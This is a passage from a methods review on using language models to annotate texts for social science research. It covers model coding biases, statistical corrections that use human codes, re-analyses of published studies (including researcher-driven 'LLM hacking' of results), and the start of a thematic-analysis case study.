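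GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are also several generations old. The journal version added Llama 3, released in 2024, and says that training a classifier "may be preferable" to using a language model, where the preprint said "probably preferable". The reason for this advice does not depend on the model's age. Researchers need good human codes to find out whether a model's errors are systematic, and once they have those codes they can train a classifier on them. But checking for systematic errors usually takes fewer codes than training a classifier, so the advice suits large projects better than small ones.

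Trained classifiers can still compete with current models on some tasks. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) had eight models sort sentences from election manifestos into the 56 categories of the Manifesto Project, an international coding scheme. The four stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the exact category for 31 to 48% of sentences and the right broad policy area for 53 to 65%. ManifestoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human-coded manifestos, chose the exact category for 52% of sentences in a different set. Li and Fang limited the models' reasoning and sampled rare categories heavily, so a well-funded project would probably get higher scores. Still, the scheme depends on conventions that are not clear from the category names, such as where general economic goals end and economic growth begins. A classifier can learn these conventions from thousands of examples,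 while the models had only a short codebook.

### The effect of a party's name

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested how a model codes an ambiguous sentence when given the speaker's party, which GABRIEL's tests with left-wing speeches did not show. They used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Four models coded each statement as positive, neutral or negative, first with no party named and then with each of four parties named in turn.

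Naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive code by 13.9 percentage points, averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. Naming the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7 points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9. In the original experiment (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer 2018), naming the Greens or the Freedom Party also swayed ten human coders, but naming either of the two centrist parties did not.

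Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than they influence people. In the analysis that matches the human one, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive code by 45.6 percentage points for models and 22 for people. The 45.6-point effect is much larger than the 13.9-point one because it describes a typical statement, which the models usually coded as neutral without a party name. The 13.9-point effect is an average over all statements, including those that were clear whoever made them. The matched analysis also gives larger effects for coders with little random variation, as these models had, so it probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. The effect of the Social Democrats' name is better evidence of a difference, since the estimate for people was zero.

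A party's name can help a coder interpret a text. A reader who knows that the Freedom Party wrote "modern and objective" may rightly suspect that it means "stricter". But when a researcher compares the parties' positions, some of the difference in the codes will come from the model's associations with the parties. Removing names before coding reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, removed the leaders' and parties' names from 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. A simple keyword rule still flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one of the three leaders, for example because the author spoke for the government.

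Two newer studies cited by Yeste and colleagues also find that names affect models' judgements. In a 2025 experiment by Park and Kim, adding a news outlet's name to an unchanged article shifted models' ratings of its political bias towards the outlet's known leaning. In a 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, which varied only the name in each text, models treated right-wing politicians less favourably than left-wing ones.

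Models can also exaggerate a real relationship. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels for political news articles. On partisan topics, both sets of labels linked an article's sentiment to its perceived ideology in the same direction. But models not trained on human labels overstated the strength of this relationship, and training them on human labels brought their estimates closer to the human ones.

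### Hate speech and abortion

Survey respondents sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call social-desirability bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar bias in three small open models released in 2023 and 2024. The models coded tweets on six tasks, including hate speech and attitudes to abortion. The table shows their results for hate speech, where the reference labels marked 43.0% of tweets as hateful.

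| | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets coded as hateful | Share reported as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Mistral and Qwen2.5 coded more than half of the harmless tweets as hateful. Zephyr reported exactly the right share of hateful tweets, but only because it missed as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. If a team switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a project, the measured share of hate speech would rise from 43% to 75% even if the tweets hadn't changed. On a separate task about offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others.

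All three models undercounted tweets against abortion. The share was 67.5% in the reference labels, but 27.9% in Zephyr's labels and 43.9% in both Mistral's and Qwen2.5's. Kotte describes this as a drift towards neutral answers. Random guessing would also lower the share, because a model that guessed among the three labels would class 33% of tweets as against abortion. Guessing on some tweets could therefore explain much of the shortfall for Mistral and Qwen2.5, but not all of Zephyr's, because its share is below 33%.

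Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. An instruction about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure for opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, while asking for reasons before the answer raised it to 53.9%. Kotte acknowledges that the three models differ in too many ways to identify the cause of their errors, so social desirability is only one possible explanation. A leading model of 2026 may err differently.

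### Languages other than English

*Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 18 million tweets in 19 countries, found little sign that models make more mistakes in other languages than in English, although they learn mostly from English text. Measured against codes from native speakers, the model's F1 was at least 0.90 in every language except Hungarian, where it was 0.89.

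Zaghouani (2026) is less optimistic in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, citing experiments in which models too often completed Arabic sentences about food or personal names with Western examples, even after training specifically on Arabic. These experiments tested what models write, and the models may still code Arabic well. But attacks on political opponents are often easy to recognise, so a model that codes them well in many languages could still misread an idea specific to one culture.

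Zaghouani also points out that researchers turn to models for some languages because qualified human coders are hard to find, but they need those same coders to check the model. Equal F1 scores do not guarantee a fair comparison between countries, because a model could apply a code slightly too often in one language and slightly too rarely in another, yet have the same F1 in both.

### How accurate labels produce a false difference

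Suppose a researcher compares how often two groups of users express disrespect for the police, using 1,000 posts from each group. In both groups, 30% of the posts are actually disrespectful. The model finds 90% of the disrespectful posts in each group, but it wrongly flags 5% of the other posts in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because it misreads group B's slang.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
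| Disrespectful posts | 300 | 300 |
| Disrespectful posts the model finds | 270 | 270 |
| Other posts the model wrongly flags | 35 | 105 |
| Rate the model reports | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 86.5% |

The model labels about 90% of the posts correctly overall, yet its labels show a difference of 7.0 points where none exists. The usual 95% margin of error is 4.1 points, so the false difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). With 10,000 posts per group, the margin would shrink to 1.3 points and the false difference would look even more certain.

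In general, if p is the true rate, s the share of true cases the model finds and f the share of other passages it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If s and f are the same in every group, the model will not create a difference where none exists, but it will shrink any real difference to s − f times its true size. For Zephyr's hate-speech codes, s − f is 0.684 − 0.239, or about 0.45. If 20% of posts on one platform and 60% on another were hateful, Zephyr's reported rates would be about 33% and 51%. Dunivin's point that random errors tend to cancel out therefore needs qualifying, because errors that occur at the same rate in every group can still make a real difference look much smaller.

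Camuffo and colleagues warn that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate by any amount. That is too strong for a comparison of rates in two groups of equal size, where errors can change the difference by at most 10 percentage points. But if one group supplies only 5% of the passages, the model could miscode all of them and still be 95% accurate overall.

### Correcting the estimate with human codes

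The researcher can remove the false difference without making the model any better. Suppose a human coder and the model both code 200 further posts from each group, chosen at random. The researcher subtracts the model's code from the human code for each post, averages these gaps within each group, and adds the result to the model's rate:

corrected rate = model's rate on the 1,000 posts + average of (human code − model code) on the 200 posts

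In a typical sample from group B, the model wrongly flags 21 posts and misses 6, so the average gap is (6 − 21) / 200, or −7.5 points. In group A, it wrongly flags 7 and misses 6, for a gap of −0.5 points. The corrected rate is then 30.0% in both groups.

A real sample will differ somewhat from these figures. The 95% margin of error on the corrected difference is about 7.4 points, compared with 9.0 if the researcher used only the 400 human codes. To reach 7.4 points with human codes alone, the researcher would need about 300 posts per group instead of 200, so using the model saves about a third of the human coding in this example. Having the model code more posts would help only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would stay above 6 points because the size of the human sample would still limit the precision of the estimate.

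Researchers also have to make the correction separately for each group. The pooled average gap is −4.0 points. Subtracting 4 points from each group's rate would give 26.5% and 33.5%, leaving the false difference of 7 points unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore advise researchers who plan to compare groups to sample texts from each group for human coding.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For regressions, researchers can apply the same correction to individual texts, as Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, explain. They replace the code for each text with

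Ỹ = g + (S/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the model's code, Y is the human code, S is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human coding. Suppose the researcher now draws the 200 posts from the original 1,000, so that π is 0.2. Unchecked posts keep the model's code, as do checked posts that the model got right. A checked post that the model wrongly flagged gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2, or −4, and one that it missed gets 5. These values make no sense for a single post, but they give the right average because each checked mistake represents itself and about four unchecked ones. The researcher then uses Ỹ in the regression in place of the model's code.

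*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which keeps this correction but improves g. It uses the human-coded texts to learn how to predict the human code from the model's code and other information, such as the speaker's group. In group B, only 270 of the 375 posts that the model flags are disrespectful, so the method can learn to give flagged posts from that group a value near 0.72 instead of 1. To predict the code for each text, it learns only from other texts.

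Better predictions leave smaller gaps for the human sample to correct. In this example, the margin would fall from 7.4 to about 6.4 points if the method learned the shares exactly. Learning them badly would widen the margin, but the estimate would still be right on average in a large sample. Neither correction requires assumptions about how the model's errors arise.

### Why the human-coded sample must be random

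The correction works only if the checked posts represent the unchecked ones. A researcher might review only the posts that the model flagged, since the study is about those. In group B, 105 of the 375 flagged posts are wrong, so the average gap among them is −28 points, and the "corrected" rate would be 9.5%. In group A, 35 of 305 are wrong, and the rate would be 19.0%. Both rates would be far too low, and group A would now appear more disrespectful than group B.

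For the same reason, a researcher cannot base the correction only on the codes about which the model reports low confidence.

Researchers can sample flagged or doubtful texts more often than others, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Dividing by π in the formula then gives less weight to texts that were more likely to be chosen. The formula cannot correct for a sample whose selection probabilities are unknown, such as the first transcripts to arrive or the ones a coder found easy. The human coders also have to work without seeing the model's codes, or the measured gap between their codes and the model's may be too small.

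### Keeping the model's probabilities

Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category. They then tested whether the corrections worked better with these probabilities than with the most probable category alone. They used three data sets, which covered opinion in news sentences, hate speech in online comments, and types of protest event.

With either correction method, the probabilities gave more accurate regression estimates in all nine combinations of model and data set. They reduced the typical error by 3.4 to 20.8% with a correction based on prediction-powered inference, and by 0.6 to 4.1% with design-based supervised learning. The gain is probably smaller with the second method because it already uses the human codes to estimate how reliable each label is. Without correction, the probabilities improved the estimates in only five of the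 nine combinations.

The table gives the typical error of the regression estimates, in percentage points, when Claude Sonnet 5 did the coding. The human sample was 300 comments for hate speech and 450 events for protests.

| Method | Hate speech | Protest events |
|---|---|---|
| Human codes only | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model's categories, uncorrected | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| Prediction-powered inference, categories | 5.67 | 5.34 |
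| Prediction-powered inference, probabilities | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| Design-based supervised learning, categories | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| Design-based supervised learning, probabilities | 4.66 | 4.09 |

For categorical codes, prediction-powered inference did slightly worse than using the human codes alone. This can happen when the difference between human and model codes varies as much from text to text as the human codes do. Design-based supervised learning avoided the problem by estimating how much weight to give the model's codes.

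For protest events, the uncorrected codes came closest to the human results. Claude's systematic error was evidently small on this task, and correcting it with only 450 human codes introduced more error from noise than it removed from bias. The correction is still justified because a researcher cannot know in advance that the bias is small. Confidence intervals from uncorrected codes would also not account for any bias.

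The probabilities do not have to be well calibrated to improve the estimate, because the human codes correct their overall level.

### When the human codes are wrong

Both corrections move the estimate towards the result that human coding of every text would have given, including any systematic errors the human coders make. Suppose the coders overlook one in five disrespectful posts from group B because they don't recognise that group's insults. The corrected rate for group B would then be about 24%, and the researcher would report a false difference of 6 points.

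Even experts disagree about some texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where models disagreed with one another. In the manifestos Li and Fang used, 590 sentences appeared more than once in the same document, and the Manifesto Project's coders gave 161 of them more than one code. The surrounding text may justify some of these differences, but a model that sees only the sentence cannot match all the codes.

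An apparent model error can originate in the human codes or the codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) recommend finding the pairs of codes that a model confuses most often and reading the texts involved to see where the fault lies. They found incomplete or conflicting rules in two published codebooks, and revising those rules reduced errors on texts not used for the revision. Researchers should check and revise the codebook before they draw the sample for the correction, because changing a definition afterwards changes what the human codes measure.

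For subjective codes, the result can also depend on who does the human coding. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's disagreement with people varied with their demographic group. It found no detectable variation in two of three data sets, but in the third the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black evaluators and with 23 to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. A correction based mostly on one group's codes would move the estimate towards that group's reading.

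### Correcting without human codes

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) propose a correction for projects that cannot obtain good human codes. It uses the pattern of agreement among at least three models to estimate how often each one errs.

With three models and a yes/no code, each text produces one of eight patterns, such as yes-yes-no. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent figures. There are seven unknowns: the true rate and, for each model, the share of true cases it labels yes (s) and the share of other texts it wrongly labels yes (f). If the models' errors are independent of one another, the seven figures are enough to calculate the seven unknowns. The researcher also has to assume that at least one chosen model labels texts yes more often when the code applies than when it does not.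 Otherwise, the figures would fit equally well with "disrespectful" and "not disrespectful" swapped.

Once s and f are known, each code can be replaced with

(code − f) / (s − f)

where the code is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In group B of the example, a yes becomes 1.13 and a no becomes −0.20. With 37.5% yeses and 62.5% noes, the average is 0.30, which is the true rate. Egami and Shin combine these values from several models in a way that makes the result less sensitive to small mistakes in s and f.

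Taking the majority code does not solve the problem, because most models can still err more often on one group. In simulations based on 12,973 political advertisements, Egami and Shin estimated how tone differed between Facebook and television. When they used the majority code of the three best models, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in 2% of runs. With 15 models, the figure rose to 54%. The new method's intervals contained the true difference in 95% of runs with three models.

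However, the simulated models' errors were independent by design, so the simulation shows only that the method works when its main assumption holds. Real models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. Egami and Shin therefore relax the assumption to let models share errors that features of the text explain, such as its length, style or language, as long as the remaining errors are independent. If all three models misread group B's slang, the method can allow for this if those features capture the slang. In a test on real complaints to Chinese officials, where the models' errors may not have been independent, the method's 95% intervals contained the result from expert codes 86% of the time.

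Errors are harder to handle when the models all misapply the code in the same way. If all three models count complaints about slow police response as disrespect, they will agree on those posts, and the method may treat their agreement as evidence that the code applies. It would then estimate the rate of disrespect as the models apply the term, which may differ from the codebook's definition.

Egami and Shin suggest using models from different companies and varying the prompts so that the models share fewer errors. An independent human coder can also replace one of the models, even if less accurate, because people tend to make different mistakes. With four or more models, the agreement patterns provide more figures than there are unknowns, so researchers can check how well the assumption of independent errors fits them. A poor fit suggests that the errors are not independent, though a good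 fit does not prove that they are. When independence is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend having people code at least a small random sample of the texts, which researchers can use both to test the assumption and to correct the estimate if the assumption fails.

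## Published studies re-analysed with model codes

Coding errors do the most damage when they change a study's conclusion. To find out how often this happens, researchers can have a model recode texts that people have already coded, then run the same statistical test on both sets of codes. For example, if the human codes show that one party's speeches are more populist and the model's codes show no difference, a team using only the model would have published a different conclusion.

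In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used language models to redo 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies. The texts included party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey answers. Eighteen models coded them with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The team treated a difference as real if the human codes showed it with p below 0.05, and as absent otherwise.

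### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

| Error | Human codes | Model codes |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Missed effect | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Wrong sign | Group A significantly higher | Group B significantly higher |
| Wrong size | Group A significantly higher | Group A significantly higher, but by too much or too little |

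Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where a researcher's choice of configuration leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. Their counts of LLM hacking include the first three errors but not wrong effect sizes, which they report separately.

The study measures both the risk and the feasibility of hacking. The risk is the chance that a reasonable configuration picked at random leads to a wrong conclusion. Hacking is feasible if at least one reasonable configuration does. Suppose two parties' speeches are equally populist, but 4 of 100 reasonable configurations produce a significant difference. An honest researcher who picks one configuration at random has a 4% risk of reaching the wrong conclusion, but a dishonest one can try all 100 and publish one of the four wrong results.

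To get an overall figure for each model, Baumann and colleagues calculate

risk = (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + wrong-sign rate) / 2

The false-positive rate is calculated only over hypotheses without a real difference, and the other two rates only over hypotheses with one. The result is the average of two error rates, so a coder who never found a difference would score 50%.

### How often an honest researcher would go wrong

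| | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The risk was about 31% for the strongest models and about 50% for the smallest, which is about the same risk a researcher would run by reporting no difference every time.

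The main advantage of larger models was that they missed fewer real differences and reversed the direction of fewer. Size had less effect on the false positive rate, which fell from 33% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 27% for the largest but was about 26% for both the smallest and the largest Llama models. The lowest rate for any model was roughly five times the 5% that researchers expect from a significance test.

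Even when a model's codes showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was often wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and the smallest Llama model's by 77%. Measuring how much more often one party uses populist rhetoric therefore requires better codes than finding out which party uses it more.

The risk also varied greatly between tasks. For GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humour, 14% for economic ideology in British manifestos and 49% for the ideology of news articles. Models usually do best on codes that a passage states explicitly, but the low figure for humour shows that explicitness does not reliably predict whether a model will preserve a particular study's conclusion.

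### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find which features of a test were associated with wrong conclusions. Of the variation the regression explained, 56.6% came from whether a significant difference had been found, 20.8% from the task, 10.2% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, 7.7% from the model's F1, and about 0.1% from the type of prompt. Together, these features explained only 15% of the total variation, so a researcher cannot use them to tell whether a particular conclusion is correct.

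The study's summary nevertheless names closeness to the significance threshold as the strongest predictor. When the human codes gave a p-value just above 0.05, the model codes produced a significant result in nearly 70% of cases. This is partly because of how the study defines a false positive. If the human codes give p = 0.06 and changing a few of them gives p = 0.04, the study counts a false positive even though the two estimates are almost the same. In the essay *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card attributes such cases to the fragility of any fixed threshold rather than to language models.

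Baumann and colleagues tested the difference between the model's estimate and the human one. It was significant in 58 to 66% of cases where the conclusion was wrong, depending on the model, and in 21 to 28% of cases where it was correct. Most of the errors therefore reflect a real disagreement between the human and model codes, but the other 34 to 42% could have come from small differences that happened to move a result across the significance threshold.

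Neither a high F1 nor passing the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues guaranteed a correct conclusion. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion.

The regression's small figure for prompts covers only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief, not the effect of its specific wording. For the same model and task, the best and worst prompts differed in F1 by more than 10 percentage points on average, and the regression would have attributed much of that difference to the model's performance. Adding examples or detail therefore does not by itself protect a study from a badly worded prompt, which can still ruin it.

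### Choosing a result on purpose

Across all models and prompts, at least one configuration produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference. When there was a real difference, at least one configuration missed it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%.

The number of attempts explains much of this. Most hypotheses had around 90 configurations, many of them built on very small models. If each configuration had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time. Baumann and colleagues write that a handful of reworded prompts is enough to make almost anything significant, but the 94.4% also depends on being free to choose among 18 models. If a dishonest researcher used only the seven best models, to which no reviewer would object, false positives would still be possible for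 69.7% of hypotheses and missed effects for 68.1%.

LLM hacking resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data, such as by dropping outliers or adding variables, until the result is significant. In LLM hacking, the researcher can keep the same analysis and change the codes that go into it. Baumann and colleagues regard the two as separate dangers that add up. Card regards LLM hacking as a special case of p-hacking, because the texts are the data and a model's coding of them is already analysis.

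If a researcher publishes the coded data, anyone can check for p-hacking by rerunning the analysis with other variables or without the outliers. To detect LLM hacking, someone has to code the texts again, because the published codes don't show which configurations the researcher tried and discarded.

Trying many configurations is also cheap. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 for all the labels and confidence scores they collected from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on about 145,000 texts. A researcher could also manipulate human coding by recruiting sympathetic coders or slanting their instructions, but each attempt would take weeks and cost a lot.

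Researchers also have a motive to seek significant results. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. This pressure can affect honest researchers too. Someone who gets a disappointing result may look for faults in the prompt, find one, and rerun the coding, but would not have looked if the first result had been significant.

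A researcher can rule this out by choosing the configurations before seeing any results and then reporting the results from each. Baumann and colleagues recommend both steps, and would like researchers to report results from all reasonable configurations. Card doubts that anyone can define "all reasonable configurations" and points out that running them could be very expensive.

### Why 100 human codes prevented more false positives

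Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human codes to prevent errors, with 25 to 1,000 human codes per task. The simplest was to ignore the model and run the test on the human codes alone. With 100 human codes, this gave false positives for about 10% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. Combining human codes with uncorrected model codes for the remaining texts gave false positives for 30 to 38% of them.

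Coding more texts with a model does not remove the model's systematic errors. In the earlier example of posts about the police, these errors produced a false difference of 7 points, which was highly significant with 1,000 posts per group. A researcher with 50 human-coded posts per group would have a margin of error of about 18 points and would usually report, correctly, that the groups did not differ significantly.

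But such a large margin also hides real differences. Suppose that 30% of the posts in group A and 40% in group B are disrespectful. With 50 human codes per group (100 in total), the researcher would find a significant difference only about 18% of the time, so a sample of this size prevents false positives largely because it rarely produces significant results at all. With 500 per group, the researcher would find the difference about 91% of the time.

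The team also tested two methods that use human codes to correct the estimate. Design-based supervised learning uses these codes to learn how the model errs. Confidence-driven inference, developed by Gligorić and colleagues, has people code more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. With as few as 100 human codes, confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the expected 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially. But the rate of missed effects and wrong signs rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected combination.

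Baumann and colleagues stress that this trade-off is not a failure of the methods. Analyses with uncorrected codes detect more effects partly because their margins of error are too narrow. A correction widens the margins to reflect the limited information that 100 human codes provide.

More surprisingly, no method that used a model, even with a correction, did better on average than human codes alone. With 1,000 human codes and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%. In theory, a good correction should be at least as precise as the human codes alone, since it uses those codes plus extra information. Card suspects that a few unusual cases distorted the average. Small samples are another likely cause, because a few dozen examples are not enough to estimate a model's errors. When the software for design-based supervised learning failed because there were too few human codes, the team had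 to try other settings until the software produced an estimate.

The comparison also favours human codes by design. It treats the full set of human codes as correct, so a sample of them cannot contain coding errors, although a human-coded sample in a real project would contain some.

Wang and Li obtained better results for design-based supervised learning with newer models and 300 to 500 human judgements. When the method used the models' probabilities, its typical error was 8 to 21% lower than with human codes alone in all nine combinations of model and data set. Matching this precision without a model would take roughly 20 to 60% more human codes. Wang and Li measured the size of the errors in the estimates but did not count wrong conclusions. This gain is worth having if the human codes already exist, but it will not make a small difference detectable in a sample of 100.

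### How far to trust the 31%

Baumann and colleagues count every departure from the human result as a model error. Card objects that the human codes vary in quality and that a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who produced them. Some of the "missed effects" could then be false positives in the human codes.

In the task of coding the ideology of tweets, the data set had objectively correct labels, so human coding errors could not affect the result. GPT-4o's risk on this task was 30%, close to its average over all tasks. Faulty human codes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole problem, though this evidence comes from only one task.

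The team removed texts on which the human coders had disagreed, to make the human codes more dependable. This probably made the remaining texts easier for the models than those in a real project, so the true risk could be higher. The removals also weaken the study's finding that the risk was unrelated to how well human coders agreed. Afterwards, agreement was perfect on most tasks where the team could calculate it, and only five tasks had an alpha below 1, which is too few to show that agreement does not matter.

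Only 48.1% of the hypotheses used information that came with the data, such as an author's sex or party. For the rest, the team split the texts by keyword, by length or at random. Card points out that few researchers would want to test such hypotheses, and that a keyword or the length of a text can influence the model's code directly. For example, if a model tends to code any tweet containing "Trump" as negative, a comparison of tweets with and without that word will show the full effect of the error.

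Card also regrets that Baumann and colleagues did not report the random splits separately. Two randomly chosen halves of a data set differ only by chance, so even a poor model should produce false positives for only about 5% of these hypotheses. Including them would have lowered the average, so the rate for the other hypotheses must have been higher than the 26% reported for the best models. Hiding a difference, however, should be much harder when the difference is large and well known, such as the gap between Republicans and Democrats on many issues, and the researcher must use a good model.

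The study's most obvious limit is its models. The best was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. All the models had to answer within 20 tokens, or about 15 words, which left no room to reason first. More accurate models generally had a lower risk, so current ones should do better, but it is hard to predict by how much because the gains had begun to shrink. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered the Llama models' risk by 14 points, but going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by only 5.

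### Re-analyses of the original tests

A stronger design is to repeat the original researchers' tests with model codes. Eddie Yang and colleagues did this for 14 articles from leading political science journals, using 15 models. They reported that the models' codes agreed poorly with the original ones and only moderately with one another (Yang 2025). The model codes changed the original conclusion 37% of the time, according to *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, a page of reading notes on the paper.

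That is close to the figures of Baumann and colleagues, although political scientists had chosen to study these hypotheses. This suggests that artificial hypotheses did not cause the problem. But some of the 15 models had only 4 billion parameters. The original codes also sometimes came from trained classifiers instead of people, so a changed conclusion did not always mean that the model had made an error.

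In *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research*, Carlson and Burbano examined how the choice of prompt affected the answer to a single research question. They had models identify sustainability claims in crowdfunding projects and then estimated how such claims were related to a project's performance. The models matched or exceeded traditional methods at lower cost, but even with good average accuracy, changes in the prompt could significantly affect both the codes and the later analysis. They recommend repeating the whole analysis with other prompts to see whether the estimated relationship holds.

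Unlike these studies, *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) shows how often a conclusion changes when other people code the texts again. It re-analyses three published experiments in which participants exchanged written messages. New research assistants coded the messages, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat were given the same instructions. Each model coded the messages five times, and the team used the majority answer. They then repeated 12 of the original statistical tests, counting results as significant if p was below 0.10.

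| Codes compared | Average kappa | Same direction | Same verdict on significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and new human coders | 0.75 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| New and original human coders | 0.68 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Replacing the original human coders with other people changed the conclusion of 3 of 12 tests. Twelve tests are too few to show that models are as dependable as people, but they show that some changed conclusions are normal when anyone recodes ambiguous messages. Part of the risk that Baumann and colleagues measured would probably remain if a second human team replaced the models.

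Baranski and colleagues also used a simulation to show that a model can agree well with a human coder and still distort a study's findings. They assumed that human coders are right 90% of the time, so two of them agree on 82% of messages. The model imitates one of these coders and also agrees with that coder on 82%, so by this measure it looks as good as a second human coder. But it repeats the coder's mistakes and adds its own, so it is right on only 75.6% of messages. In the simulated data, a message of the type being coded made the reader 15 percentage points more likely to act. The typical estimate was 11.8 points with the human codes and 7.6 with the model's. In 36% of the simulated studies in which the model passed the agreement test, the effect was statistically significant with one set of codes but not with the other.

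This assumes that the model only imitates a coder. If it judges the messages independently and as accurately as a person, its codes are as likely as a person's to reveal the effect.

In the real experiments, one of the worst disagreements was over a bargaining game in which two of three players could agree to share the money and leave the third with nothing. The human coders found discussion of such deals in 40.0% of conversations and the models in 20.5%, because the models often failed to interpret shorthand proposals such as "50-50 me you?". When Baranski and colleagues explained the shorthand in the prompt, the models' figure rose to 43.1% and kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Giving the models examples on which all the human coders agreed had not helped.

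The new prompt also recovered a result from the original article. When players who voted on proposals discussed such deals, the deals were more likely to happen (p = 0.036 in the original). The models' codes gave p = 0.100 with the first prompt and p = 0.043 with the new one. But the new human coders' codes gave p = 0.38, so it is not clear that the original result was the right one to recover.

Baranski and colleagues report every prompt they tried, and the shorthand did need explaining. But a researcher who kept revising a prompt until an expected result became significant could give a similar description of the work. It is safer to look for misunderstood expressions in one part of the data, finalize the prompt before running any statistical tests, and then check it against human codes from another part.

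## Case studies and trials of researchers working with models

Most of the studies so far gave a model a finished codebook and scored the codes it returned. But in many projects, researchers develop codes as they read, search long documents before they code anything, or argue with colleagues over definitions. Case studies of teams that used models for these tasks show where a model helps or fails. Each covers one team and one or two tools, so they are weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.

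### Themes from 17 interviews in Uganda

De Paoli asked in 2023 whether a model could do an inductive thematic analysis of interviews. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) documents a recent attempt in unusual detail. The study used interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a hole that a long, obstructed labour can open between the vagina and the bladder or rectum, leaving women incontinent.

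Six researchers from Uganda and the United States first analysed the interviews themselves. They built a codebook over three rounds, in which each of them coded the same transcript alone before they met to compare. Pechilis then repeated the analysis with Versa, a private version of GPT-4o run by the University of California, San Francisco:

1. Pechilis pasted one transcript into a new chat and asked for codes and themes, with excerpts as examples.
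2. In the same chat, Pechilis asked for an overall analysis of the transcript that answered the research question.
3. After doing this for all 17 transcripts, Pechilis pasted the 17 sets of codes into a new chat and asked the model to condense them into one.
4. In another new chat, Pechilis did the same with the 17 overall analyses.

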